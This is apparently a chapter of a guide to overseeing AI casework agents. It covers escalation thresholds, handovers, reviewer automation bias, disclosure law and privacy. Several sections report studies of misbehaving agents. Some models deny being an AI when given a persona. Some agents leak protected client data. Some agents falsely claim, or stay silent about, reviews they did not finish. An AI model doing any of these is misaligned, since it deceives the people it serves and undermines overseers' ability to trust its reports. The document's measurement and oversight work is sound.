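For discretionary cases, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is right, *c*ᵣ the cost of a human review and *c*ₑ the cost of an error. If the agent escalates, the institution pays *c*ᵣ. If the agent acts, the institution pays nothing when the decision is right and *c*ₑ when it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*ₑ. Escalation is cheaper when

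*c*ᵣ < (1 − *p*) × *c*ₑ,

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − *c*ᵣ/*c*ₑ.

Suppose a review of a disputed payment costs a bank $15 and a wrong decision costs $300. The confidence threshold for acting without review is 1 − 15/300, or 95%. If the agent has a 90% chance of being right, acting costs $30 on average, so the bank should pay for the review. At 98%, the average cost falls to $6, and the agent should act.

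This rule uses the probability that the agent is right in the individual case. An agent that is right in 96% of all disputes is above the threshold on average, but it may be right in 99% of the simple disputes and only 70% of a smaller group of difficult ones. The bank would lose money by letting the agent close the difficult ones.

### What the rule assumes

The rule requires a well-calibrated probability, meaning that the agent is right in 95% of the cases where it estimates a 95% chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. If the bank's agent is overconfident by ten points, it keeps disputes in which its real chance of being right is 85%. The expected error cost of each is $45, three times the price of a review.

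A model's stated confidence may not be good enough for deciding which cases should go to a human. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the models' average stated confidence ranged from 83% to 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The researchers tuned a policy that escalated on stated confidence alone, and the best version they found did not change any model's decisions.

An institution can instead check a confidence signal against results. For example, it can have the model answer each case several times, treat the amount of agreement as a confidence level, and record how often the model is right at each level. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that, on live cases, the institution learns whether the model was right only when a person reviews the case. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to go well, the system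 may stop escalating such cases, leaving an overestimate of the model's accuracy uncorrected. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy at each level until enough reviews have come in.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer is right. Suppose she catches only a share *q* of the agent's errors, though she never spoils a correct decision. A review then saves *q* × (1 − *p*) × *c*ₑ, and the threshold becomes

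1 − *c*ᵣ/(*q* × *c*ₑ).

If the reviewer catches half the errors, the bank's threshold falls from 95% to 90%, because a less effective review is worthwhile in fewer cases. The bank would usually do better to improve the review than to accept the lower threshold.

Estimating the cost of an error is another difficulty. The bank can work out the $15 from pay and handling time, but the $300 includes harm to customers that its accounts don't record. The threshold would be 75% if an error cost $60 and 99% if it cost $1,500. A wrongful refusal may also cost more than a wrongful refund, in which case the agent should need more confidence to refuse than to pay.

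Finally, a fixed review cost assumes that a reviewer is always available. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of the delay that each escalated case causes for those behind it. If that delay costs another $15, the cost of escalation doubles and the threshold drops to 90%. The best threshold therefore depends on the length of the queue. Their model still assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) makes the same assumption but suggests that too many escalations could also make reviewers less accurate as the backlog grows. None of this should affect mandatory triggers, because an agent should not deal alone with a client in danger, however long the queue is.

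### How models set their own thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models behave according to the rule. They took recorded human decisions on hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences, and asked eight models to predict them. A fifth set, on moral dilemmas, served as a side check. Each model also received a signal about how predictable the case was, such as a statement that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction and then, in a second turn, chose whether to implement that prediction or escalate the case to a human.

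The researchers plotted each model's escalation rate against the accuracy stated in the signal and fitted a straight line. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation. Above that threshold, the model usually acts alone.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
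| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if the signal indicated perfect accuracy. Size and family did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The models were not told what an error or a review cost in these runs, so their thresholds are defaults, not mistakes. These defaults would still matter to the bank with the 95% threshold. If it used a model with GPT-5-mini's default, the model would usually act alone on a dispute when it had a 60% chance of being right, at an expected cost of $120.

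To estimate each model's confidence in its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy signal and measured how often the model escalated. They then found the stated accuracy that had previously produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average implied accuracy of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but in individual conditions the implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high. The method assumes that escalation reflects only confidence, but some models did not escalate steadily less as the stated accuracy rose, so something else was influencing them too.

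Instructions helped, though not equally. The researchers told two models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, which sets the threshold at 75%, and counted how often the models' choices matched the rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

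They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of a review. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training. Without the signal, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of right choices fell to about 84%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, the share fell to between 48% and 68%.

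Fine-tuning therefore taught the model the arithmetic, but a benefits office would still lack the main input. Its agent isn't given a probability, such as 85%, that it is right about a particular client's late report. The tasks were also yes-or-no predictions without a conversation or an incomplete file, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to casework. An office can still use the study's method by varying the difficulty of its test cases and recording where its own agent starts to escalate.

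### Missed and unneeded escalations

Suppose expert reviewers go through all 10,000 of the benefits office's cases for one month and decide which ones needed a human.

| | Needed a human | Did not need a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Closed by the agent | 300 | 8,200 | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

The agent escalated 900 of the 1,200 cases that needed a human and missed the other 300, so its recall is 75%. It escalated 1,500 cases in total, 600 of them unnecessarily, so its precision is 60%.

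The escalation rate, 15%, doesn't measure any of this. An agent that picked 1,500 cases at random would have the same rate, but it would catch only about 180 of the 1,200 cases that needed a person, for a recall of 15% and a precision of 12%. Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 15% to 12%, managers will see the same saving in staff time whether the agent has stopped sending 300 cases it could have closed or started keeping 300 that needed a person.

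Missed escalations and wrong decisions overlap only partly. An agent that changes a payment beyond its authority has missed an escalation even if the amount is right, so the case is a false pass. Some of the agent's 340 wrong payments will be in cases that looked routine, and no sensible rule would have sent them to a human.

An escalation can be justified even if the caseworker ends up agreeing with the agent, so counting every such escalation as unneeded would penalise an agent for following the cost rule. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of being right in each of 100 of the bank's disputes. Reviewing them all costs $1,500, while leaving them to the agent has an expected cost of $3,000, so all 100 should go to a person. The reviewers will confirm about 90 of the agent's proposals, and if those escalations are counted as unneeded, the agent's escalation precision will be only about 10%.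 Whoever sets the reference decision on escalation should therefore base it on what the agent had reason to do at the time.

Recall should also be measured separately for different triggers. Suppose 200 of the 1,200 cases had a mandatory trigger, and the agent escalated 120 of those and 780 of the other 1,000. Its overall recall is still 75%, but it missed 40% of the cases it was required to escalate. When the trigger is danger to a person, an office would do better to investigate every miss it finds than to rely on a percentage.

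A weighted score can combine the two kinds of error, as it can for wrongful denials and grants. Zheng and colleagues gave one point for each correct decision about whether to escalate, and subtracted one for each unneeded escalation and five for each missed one. On this scale the benefits agent scores 9,100 − 600 − 1,500 = 7,000, or 0.70 per case. An agent that never escalated would score 0.28 per case. The researchers say their five-to-one ratio does not estimate clinical harm or staffing costs, so an office would have to justify its own ratio.

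As in the search for wrong payments, recall is the harder figure to measure, because the 300 missed cases are among the 8,500 that the agent closed, and the office has to sample those. An LLM judge could check all 8,500, but even an accurate judge would raise many false alarms. If it were right 89% of the time on both kinds of case, like the best single model on Mazza and Levi's rule, it would flag 267 of the 300 missed escalations along with about 900 cases that the agent was right to close, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports handover precision and recall above 90% each on a narrower task, sorting bank customers in distress.

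### What makes a good handover

An agent can escalate the right case and still leave the client no better off. For the handover to help, the caseworker has to receive the case while she can still change the result, have the information she needs to decide it, and act on it. Timing, content and response need separate measures, because a handover that succeeds on one can fail on another without anyone noticing.

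*Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design proposal, proposes that the handover include the full conversation, the client's original request, any partial results and the state of the task when the agent stopped. The agent should also explain what it was trying to do and which trigger caused the handover. In casework, the caseworker also needs to know which facts the agent verified, what it has told the client and which deadlines are running.

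A complete transcript may be too long to read, but a summary can leave out the most important line. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to a condition that blocks further work when one agent passes a task to another. In one version, a deadline or plan came before the condition. In another, the summary left an unresolved approval for the next agent to deal with. An auditing model judged that information had been lost in 28% of 120 handovers in each version, compared with none when the condition was passed on directly. In the benefits office, "do not pay until identity is confirmed" might become "identity check outstanding". The experiment involved only agents. An experienced caseworker might spot the gap, but she might also have no reason to look for it.

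Commercial products already pass on the context. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examined the documentation for three of them. Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, Salesforce Agentforce keeps the whole email thread, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-generated summary. None of the documentation describes a test of whether the person receiving the case understood it.

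The office could easily test whether handovers worked. For a sample of them, it could ask the caseworker to write down what the client wants, what the agent has done and what remains to be decided, and then compare her answers with the file. It could also count how often clients have to repeat information they have already given.

### Alibaba's field experiment

The best evidence on what people do after a handover comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, covering 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. From August 15, 302 randomly chosen workers each supervised an AI agent on standardised requests while handling other requests themselves. The other 345 handled all requests without the agent.

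Requests suitable for the agent made up only 5.8% of the chats. On those, the supervised agent shortened chats by about 15% but lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days did not change significantly in the main analysis, though it rose in a second analysis by worker and hour. On requests people handled alone, workers who had access to the agent were slightly faster, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. They also switched between chats less often, so the agent probably freed some of their attention. Workers were assigned at random, so these comparisons are strong evidence about Alibaba's system at that time.

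Wang and colleagues then grouped the 11,069 chats that the agent started according to whether and how they reached a human. Monitoring software escalated some because the agent could not handle the request (technical escalation) and others because the customer showed frustration or doubt (emotional escalation). In others, workers took over on their own initiative. The table compares each group with similar chats that workers without an agent handled from start to finish.

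| Type of escalation | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 4,879 | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Started by the worker | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| None | 3,874 | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper gives smaller increases in duration, such as 41% for emotional escalations, because it reads the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages.)

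Workers who took over after technical escalations restored the quality of service, though the chats took longer. They did not restore it after emotional escalations. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to timing. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, while technical escalations and those that workers started came earlier, when customers were less annoyed.

The comparisons by type are weaker evidence than the main results because they rest on matching. The researchers paired each of the agent's chats with one from the other group that resembled it on twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. But a chat counts as an emotional escalation only because the customer became frustrated, and the customer in the paired chat may have stayed calm. Some of the 0.93-point drop may therefore reflect the customers' frustration rather than how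 the handover went. Workers may also have chosen to take over the chats they thought they could save. Imperfect matching makes two of the other results more convincing, however. Technical escalations turned out as well as their matched chats despite probably being harder, and customers rated chats without any escalation much lower than their matches, even though those chats were probably easier.

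Workers also put less effort into the emotional cases after taking over. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 in technical cases, and an LLM judge rated them lower on seeking information, offering solutions and taking initiative, though not on empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when a chat seems beyond rescue. The gap in messages is only about 10%, so it can hardly explain the whole drop in ratings. The pay scheme may have lowered effort in general, since workers earned a quality bonus on requests that only people could handle, while pay for the agent's type of request depended on volume. But that would not explain why they tried less in emotional cases than in technical ones.

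Online shopping complaints are simpler than benefit claims, and results from a 2024 agent don't show how often a current one needs help. Customers' and workers' reactions have probably changed less. An office that escalates only when a client is visibly angry may be escalating too late. It should compare the results of handovers by what triggered them and by how long the client had already spent with the agent. A rule that counts unresolved requests, like the one in Mazza and Levi's test, could prompt a handover before the client gets angry.

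### Reviewers who approve what the agent proposes

A handover often includes the agent's proposed decision. The caseworker's review is useful only if she notices when the proposal is wrong. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, even when they have information that contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Many case systems could produce the same effect, for example by requiring one click to approve a proposal but a written justification to reject it.

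The evidence for automation bias is more mixed when professionals do their own work. Among the experiments covered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing tasks unlike their usual work. When experts did a task from their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent.

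Two studies suggest that experienced child welfare staff also use risk scores selectively. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) examined a period when a fault caused a screening tool to show wrong risk scores to the staff who handled calls. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

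*Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. Withholding the agent's suggestions from every reviewer could lose similar gains.

A risk score is also easier to set aside than a finished case with a plausible explanation. Workload may matter as much as psychology. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, estimates its risk and decides whether to check it properly. As the queue grows, each minute of checking delays more cases, so she raises the level of risk that prompts a check, and more drafts go unchecked. The benefits agent's 600 unneeded escalations could do harm in this way, by taking attention from the 900 that needed it.

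A high approval rate may mean that the agent is good or that caseworkers approve its proposals without checking them. The 91% agreement rate at Doctronic, for example, could mean either. One way to check is to have a second caseworker decide some of the same cases without seeing the agent's proposals. If the second caseworker disagrees with the agent much more often than the first does, the first is probably deferring to the agent.

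Another check is to plant proposals with known errors in the review queue, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching clients. Suppose the bank plants 50 and its reviewers correct 30. The estimate of *q* is then 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. If a review costs $15 and an error costs $300, the bank should escalate discretionary disputes when the agent's chance of being right is below about 92%. If reviewers corrected every error, the threshold would be 95%.

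## What the agent must tell people and what it must keep confidential

A reviewer who corrects a wrong proposal depends on what the agent has told her about the case, and the client usually knows only what the agent has written to her. Disclosure is the giving of information by the agent to the client, to a third party or to its own institution. It is correct when it meets five conditions:

- **Content:** the agent gives the information that the situation calls for, and no more.
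- **Recipient:** the information goes to a person who should have it.
- **Timing:** it arrives while the recipient can still use it.
- **Authority:** a law, a rule of the institution or the client's consent requires or allows it.
- **Truth and clarity:** it is true, and the recipient can understand it.

An agent can also break these conditions by saying nothing, as when an agent in *CXBench* did not tell the bank customer about written confirmation. A letter that explains a lower payment with "reason code 47" is true, but few clients will understand it. The letter is also late if it arrives a week after the payment dropped.

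| Recipient | What the agent should tell them | What it should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Client | That an AI is involved, the decision and its reasons, how to appeal, what is still uncertain, and any mistake that affected her | Other people's information, and anything the law keeps secret from her |
| Third party | What a rule or the client's consent allows | Everything else, including whether someone is a client |
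| Institution | Failures, doubtful facts, mistakes, and steps that the agent did not carry out | Personal details that the work does not require |

Laws often require the notice about AI, the reasons and the appeal rights. The institution's own rules may have to require the agent to state uncertainty and admit mistakes, but clients rely on these duties just as much. For example, if an agent presents a provisional payment as final, the client may sign a lease counting on that money.

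### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design the system so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A benefits office that builds its own agent is therefore a provider.

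The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It must do so again when someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as complaints handling, insurance and health advice. Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor calling the agent an "assistant" is enough by itself. The duty does not apply to interactions that are obviously with an AI or to systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

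Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. Those whose systems were already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

The duty to inform people covers conversations with an AI, so it may not apply when an AI only contributes to a decision. For example, it does not apply when a customer-service worker uses AI tools to help her write to a client, because the client is dealing with the worker. So if an agent drafts and a caseworker decides, the client may never be told about the agent. The Act also requires that people be told when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but its high-risk rules do not apply yet.

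In the United States, the main rules on disclosing that an agent is AI are state laws, and they mostly concern commerce. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI if the consumer clearly asks. Members of regulated occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions. A 2025 Maine law requires notice when a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. These laws may not cover a public benefits office, because it sells nothing.

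### Whether models admit to being an AI

A fixed banner can satisfy much of the legal duty, whatever the model does. The model's own answer matters when a client misses the banner, phones instead of typing, or asks halfway through. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined how people ask whether they are talking to an AI and how models answer. It gave 784 people from 49 countries an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies were direct questions. Others were indirect, such as asking whether the other party was married or could join a video call.

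The researchers then asked 17 text models the direct questions, giving each model a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, and no instruction about its identity. The models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model (18%), so a test that uses only the question "Are you a bot?" may give a misleading result.

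Instructions affected disclosure even more. The three best text models and the three best speech models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of interactions when they had no role to play, and in 52% to 78% when they had one. An instruction never to say that they were AI cut the range to between 3% and 27%. These figures do not show how often a model claimed to be human, since the grader also counted evasive answers as a failure to disclose.

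In two studies of older models, models given a professional role or human persona often did not disclose that they were AIs. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports tests in which models explained where their expertise came from. They mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no professional role, but in only 36.2% when they had one. Some models disclosed it 55 to 69 percentage points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, as a romance scammer might. They asked each model 100 times, in five wordings, whether it was an AI, and no model ever admitted it.

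None of these studies tested a deployed casework agent, but they suggest that an institution should test its agent with its actual instructions and job title, and repeat the test whenever either changes. A single line such as "speak as a member of our claims team" may lower the disclosure rate.

### Notice of a decision and the reasons for it

The client also has to learn what the agent decided and why. In the United States, the leading case is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), brought by New York residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitled recipients to timely and adequate notice of the reasons, and to a hearing before their payments ended. Recipients had to be able to present their case in person and question adverse witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial and state the reasons and evidence for the decision. But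 in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing.

Federal regulations turn the principle into lists that a reviewer can check. In SNAP, the food benefit, the office must usually send a notice at least 10 days before it cuts or ends a household's benefits. The notice must explain in easily understandable language:

- what the office proposes to do
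- why
- the right to a hearing
- whom to telephone
- whether benefits can continue until the hearing
- that the household may have to repay those benefits if it loses

Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, has a similar rule, with the usual 10 days. Its notices must also cite the regulations behind the decision.

A program can check whether the notice contains these items and when it went out. Checking that the stated reason is the real one is harder, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that had no part in the decision. Suppose the agent tells a client that their claim failed because their savings were above the limit. A tester can copy the case, lower the savings below the limit and run the copy several times. If the agent keeps refusing the claim, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The tester should also check that the savings figure in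 the notice matches the one in the records the agent read.

### What other people may learn

Whether the agent may tell someone else about a client depends on who that person is and on what terms the information is shared, as well as on how sensitive it is. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. The theory usually describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or because the law requires it. Changing any one of these can make a proper flow improper. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which may properly go to a physician but not to a bank's loan officer.

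This is why a list of secret fields is a poor guide for a casework agent. The benefits office has to tell the client what income figure it used so that she can challenge it, but it must not tell her landlord. The theory's weak point is that somebody has to establish the norms. People disagree about them, and some flows of information, such as one agent reading another's notes, may not have a settled norm yet.

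Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, dealt with the disagreement by keeping only clear cases. They had a language model judge each proposed secret from the standpoint of people with strict, pragmatic and relaxed attitudes to privacy. They kept the secret only if disclosing it was unacceptable from all three standpoints, and then had a model check it against the text of the relevant law. This produced 936 office tasks in which an agent reads and writes in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent sends the hiring manager the update along with a sensitive background-check record. None of the tasks includes a request for protected information, and the agent can complete them all without disclosing any.

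The researchers ran 12 combinations of model and agent software five times on every task. Six of them show the range:

| Agent software and model | Task completed | Leak in a single run | Leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
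| OpenClaw, Kimi K3 | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These figures do not show how often agents leak in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues worded the requests to tempt the agents, for example by asking for a briefing that could stand on its own, and did not show them the privacy rules. They also kept only tasks on which another agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The comparisons are more useful to an institution. Completing a task did not indicate that an agent had kept information confidential. Claude Opus 5 also leaked 11 percentage points more often in one agent's software than in another's, so testing the model alone would not be enough.

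The agents were most careful with information that looks secret. On average they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. Much of a case file resembles the bookings and preferences, such as who a client stays with at weekends, why she left a job, or which clinic she attends.

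A reviewer who reads only the agent's messages to people will miss some leaks. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, points out that data can leak at any step of a run. For example, a benefits agent might put a client's diagnosis into a search query or into a note that staff in another department can read. The trace therefore has to cover these steps as well as the messages.

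### Telling the institution what was not done

The institution relies on the agent's account of its own work. If the agent reports that it read every document in a case file, a caseworker is unlikely to read them all again. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such accounts with what the agents had done. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and asked each for a report that explained how it had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's capacity. The test was lenient, because one line unique to a file was enough to count it as read.

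The agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model then compared each report with the list of unread files:

| What the report said about the gap | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

So 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The models misled readers in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 runs but never just kept silent about a gap, while Grok-4.6 made eight false claims and kept silent in 54 runs. An office that counted only explicit falsehoods would think Grok-4.6 was much more honest than Claude Opus 5, even though Grok-4.6's reports misled readers more often.

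Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned the reader to look again.

In a further experiment with six models, the researchers required some agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. These runs covered more files, but when they still fell short, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose the shortfall. This may be because training rewards reports that look complete, but the researchers did not test this.

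The rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers designed to be demanding, and most of the tasks concern software, so they should not be treated as rates for casework. But reading a set of documents and reporting on them is a large part of a caseworker's job, and comparing the agent's report with its trace would work in the same way on a benefits file.

Some false reports are harder to detect because the agent did most of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that changed some code, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the person who needed it did not have it. Claims that overstated success made up 69% of the false claims in that study. A benefits agent could similarly write a correct letter, save it in the file without sending it, and report that it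 had informed the client. The office should therefore check that claim against the mail system's record rather than just checking that the letter exists.

### Four hard cases

**A relative asks for a client's address.** A man writes that he is a client's brother, that their mother is dying and that he needs his sister's new address. All of this may be true, and she may still have moved to get away from him. However urgent the request, the agent may disclose her address to a relative only if she consents or a specific rule allows it. Even the reply "I cannot give you her address" reveals that she is a client. It is safer for the agent to say, whoever the request is about, that the office does not confirm who its clients are but will forward a message if it holds a file for that person. A caseworker should then decide how to contact her. Tests should include requests about people who have no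 file, because a different reply about them would reveal who is a client.

**A client reveals the abuse of a child.** While reporting a change in her household, a client mentions that her partner beats her son. She may expect the conversation to stay within the benefits office, but child-protection rules can override that expectation. Every US state requires at least some people, often including teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse, though the details differ. The agent should pass the case at once to a person who is trained and authorised to act. It should include the client's own words without concluding that abuse has occurred. It should not promise her secrecy, since that promise would be false. The person who receives the case should decide whether to tell her about the report straight away, because her partner may be reading her messages. Sending escalations in a weekly batch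 would be too slow, even if the agent did everything else correctly.

Suppose a client under investigation for fraud asks why his payment is late and whether anyone is investigating him. If the rules keep the inquiry secret, the agent must neither reveal nor deny it. US law, for example, forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported him for suspicious activity. The agent can give a true but limited answer, such as that the payment is under review and he will hear by a certain date. It should give the same answer to all clients with delayed payments who ask about investigations. If it declines to comment only when there is an inquiry, clients will learn that declining means they are being investigated. Even when the inquiry is secret, if the office cuts his benefit, it must still notify him and give him whatever reasons and appeal rights the rules provide. The AI Act's exception for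 crime covers systems that the law authorises for that purpose, and an inquiry into one client would not normally bring an ordinary benefits agent within it. The simplest way to protect the secret is to keep the inquiry out of the records that the agent can read.

**The agent finds its own earlier error.** In October the agent opens the file of the woman whose employer cut her hours, and sees that in July it treated four weeks' pay as a month's. It has understated her income and overpaid her for three months. Correcting only the October figure would leave her with a debt she doesn't know about, and she may already be spending the overpayment. The agent should tell her what went wrong, which months it affects, what is still uncertain and how to dispute the office's figures. Blaming "a system adjustment" would be unclear and misleading. The agent may not have the authority to decide whether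 she must repay the money or to accept liability for the mistake, so a caseworker should handle those questions. The agent should also tell the institution about the error the same day, since it may have misread other payslips in the same way.

### Measures and their denominators

An office can count four kinds of disclosure failure: omission, false statement, excess disclosure and lateness. It needs to divide each count by the number of times that failure could have happened.

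| Measure | Failures counted | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Required items that the recipient never got | Required items that fell due |
| False statement | Untrue statements | Statements that a reviewer could check |
| False completion (one kind of false statement) | Unfinished steps that the agent reported as done | Unfinished steps |
| Excess disclosure | Exchanges in which the agent gave out something it should have held back | Exchanges in which it had such information and could have given it out |
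| Lateness | Required items that arrived after the deadline | Required items whose deadline has passed |

Suppose the benefits office's agent cuts the payments of 400 clients in a month. It sends 360 notices on time and 24 late, and never sends the other 16. The lateness rate is 24 out of 400, or 6%. Dividing by the 384 notices it sent would give almost the same figure here, but would reward an agent for not sending notices once they were late.

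Each of the 400 required notices must include six items, which makes 2,400 items in all. Sixteen notices are missing, which accounts for 96 missing items, and another 32 notices lack the paragraph on appeals. The overall omission rate is 128 out of 2,400, or 5.3%. For appeal rights alone, the rate is 48 out of 400, or 12%, so important items should have their own rate. Dividing those 48 clients by all 8,500 cases that the agent closed would give a rate of 0.6%, but most of those cases never needed the paragraph.

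The leak rate also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose 250 messages come from relatives, landlords and people who fail the identity check, and the agent gives away protected information in 10 of those exchanges. That is 4% of the exchanges where it risked a leak, but only 0.1% of the month's 10,000 cases. Guo and colleagues also count only the runs where a leak was possible when they compare how often leaks end up in different applications. They include a run only if the agent had read the protected information and could write to that application.

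Models can rank differently on false completion depending on whether the rate is calculated over all runs or only incomplete ones. In Smyth and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs and GPT-5.6-luna in 44. But Fable 5 opened every file more often, so it had only 53 incomplete runs to luna's 78. It made the false claim in 74% of those incomplete runs, compared with 56% for luna. An office can use the share of all runs to estimate how many false reports to expect, and the share of incomplete runs to judge how far to trust a report when something has gone wrong. If reports that didn't mention the gap are also counted, 75% of Fable 5's incomplete reviews were misleading and 96% of luna's, which reverses the order again.

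To measure how promptly an agent admits its mistakes, the office should record the time until the client hears of each one, both from when the agent noticed it and from when the agent made it. If the office used only the first measure, an agent that never noticed its mistakes would have a perfect score. The second measure should include mistakes that reviewers find first.

None of these measures shows whether the client understood. To find out, the office could use the same check as for handovers and ask a sample of clients to explain in their own words what changed, why, and what they can do about it. It would report the results as a share of all the clients asked and count those who did not answer separately, since people who could not follow the letter may be the least likely to reply.

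### How a filter against leaks can cause omissions

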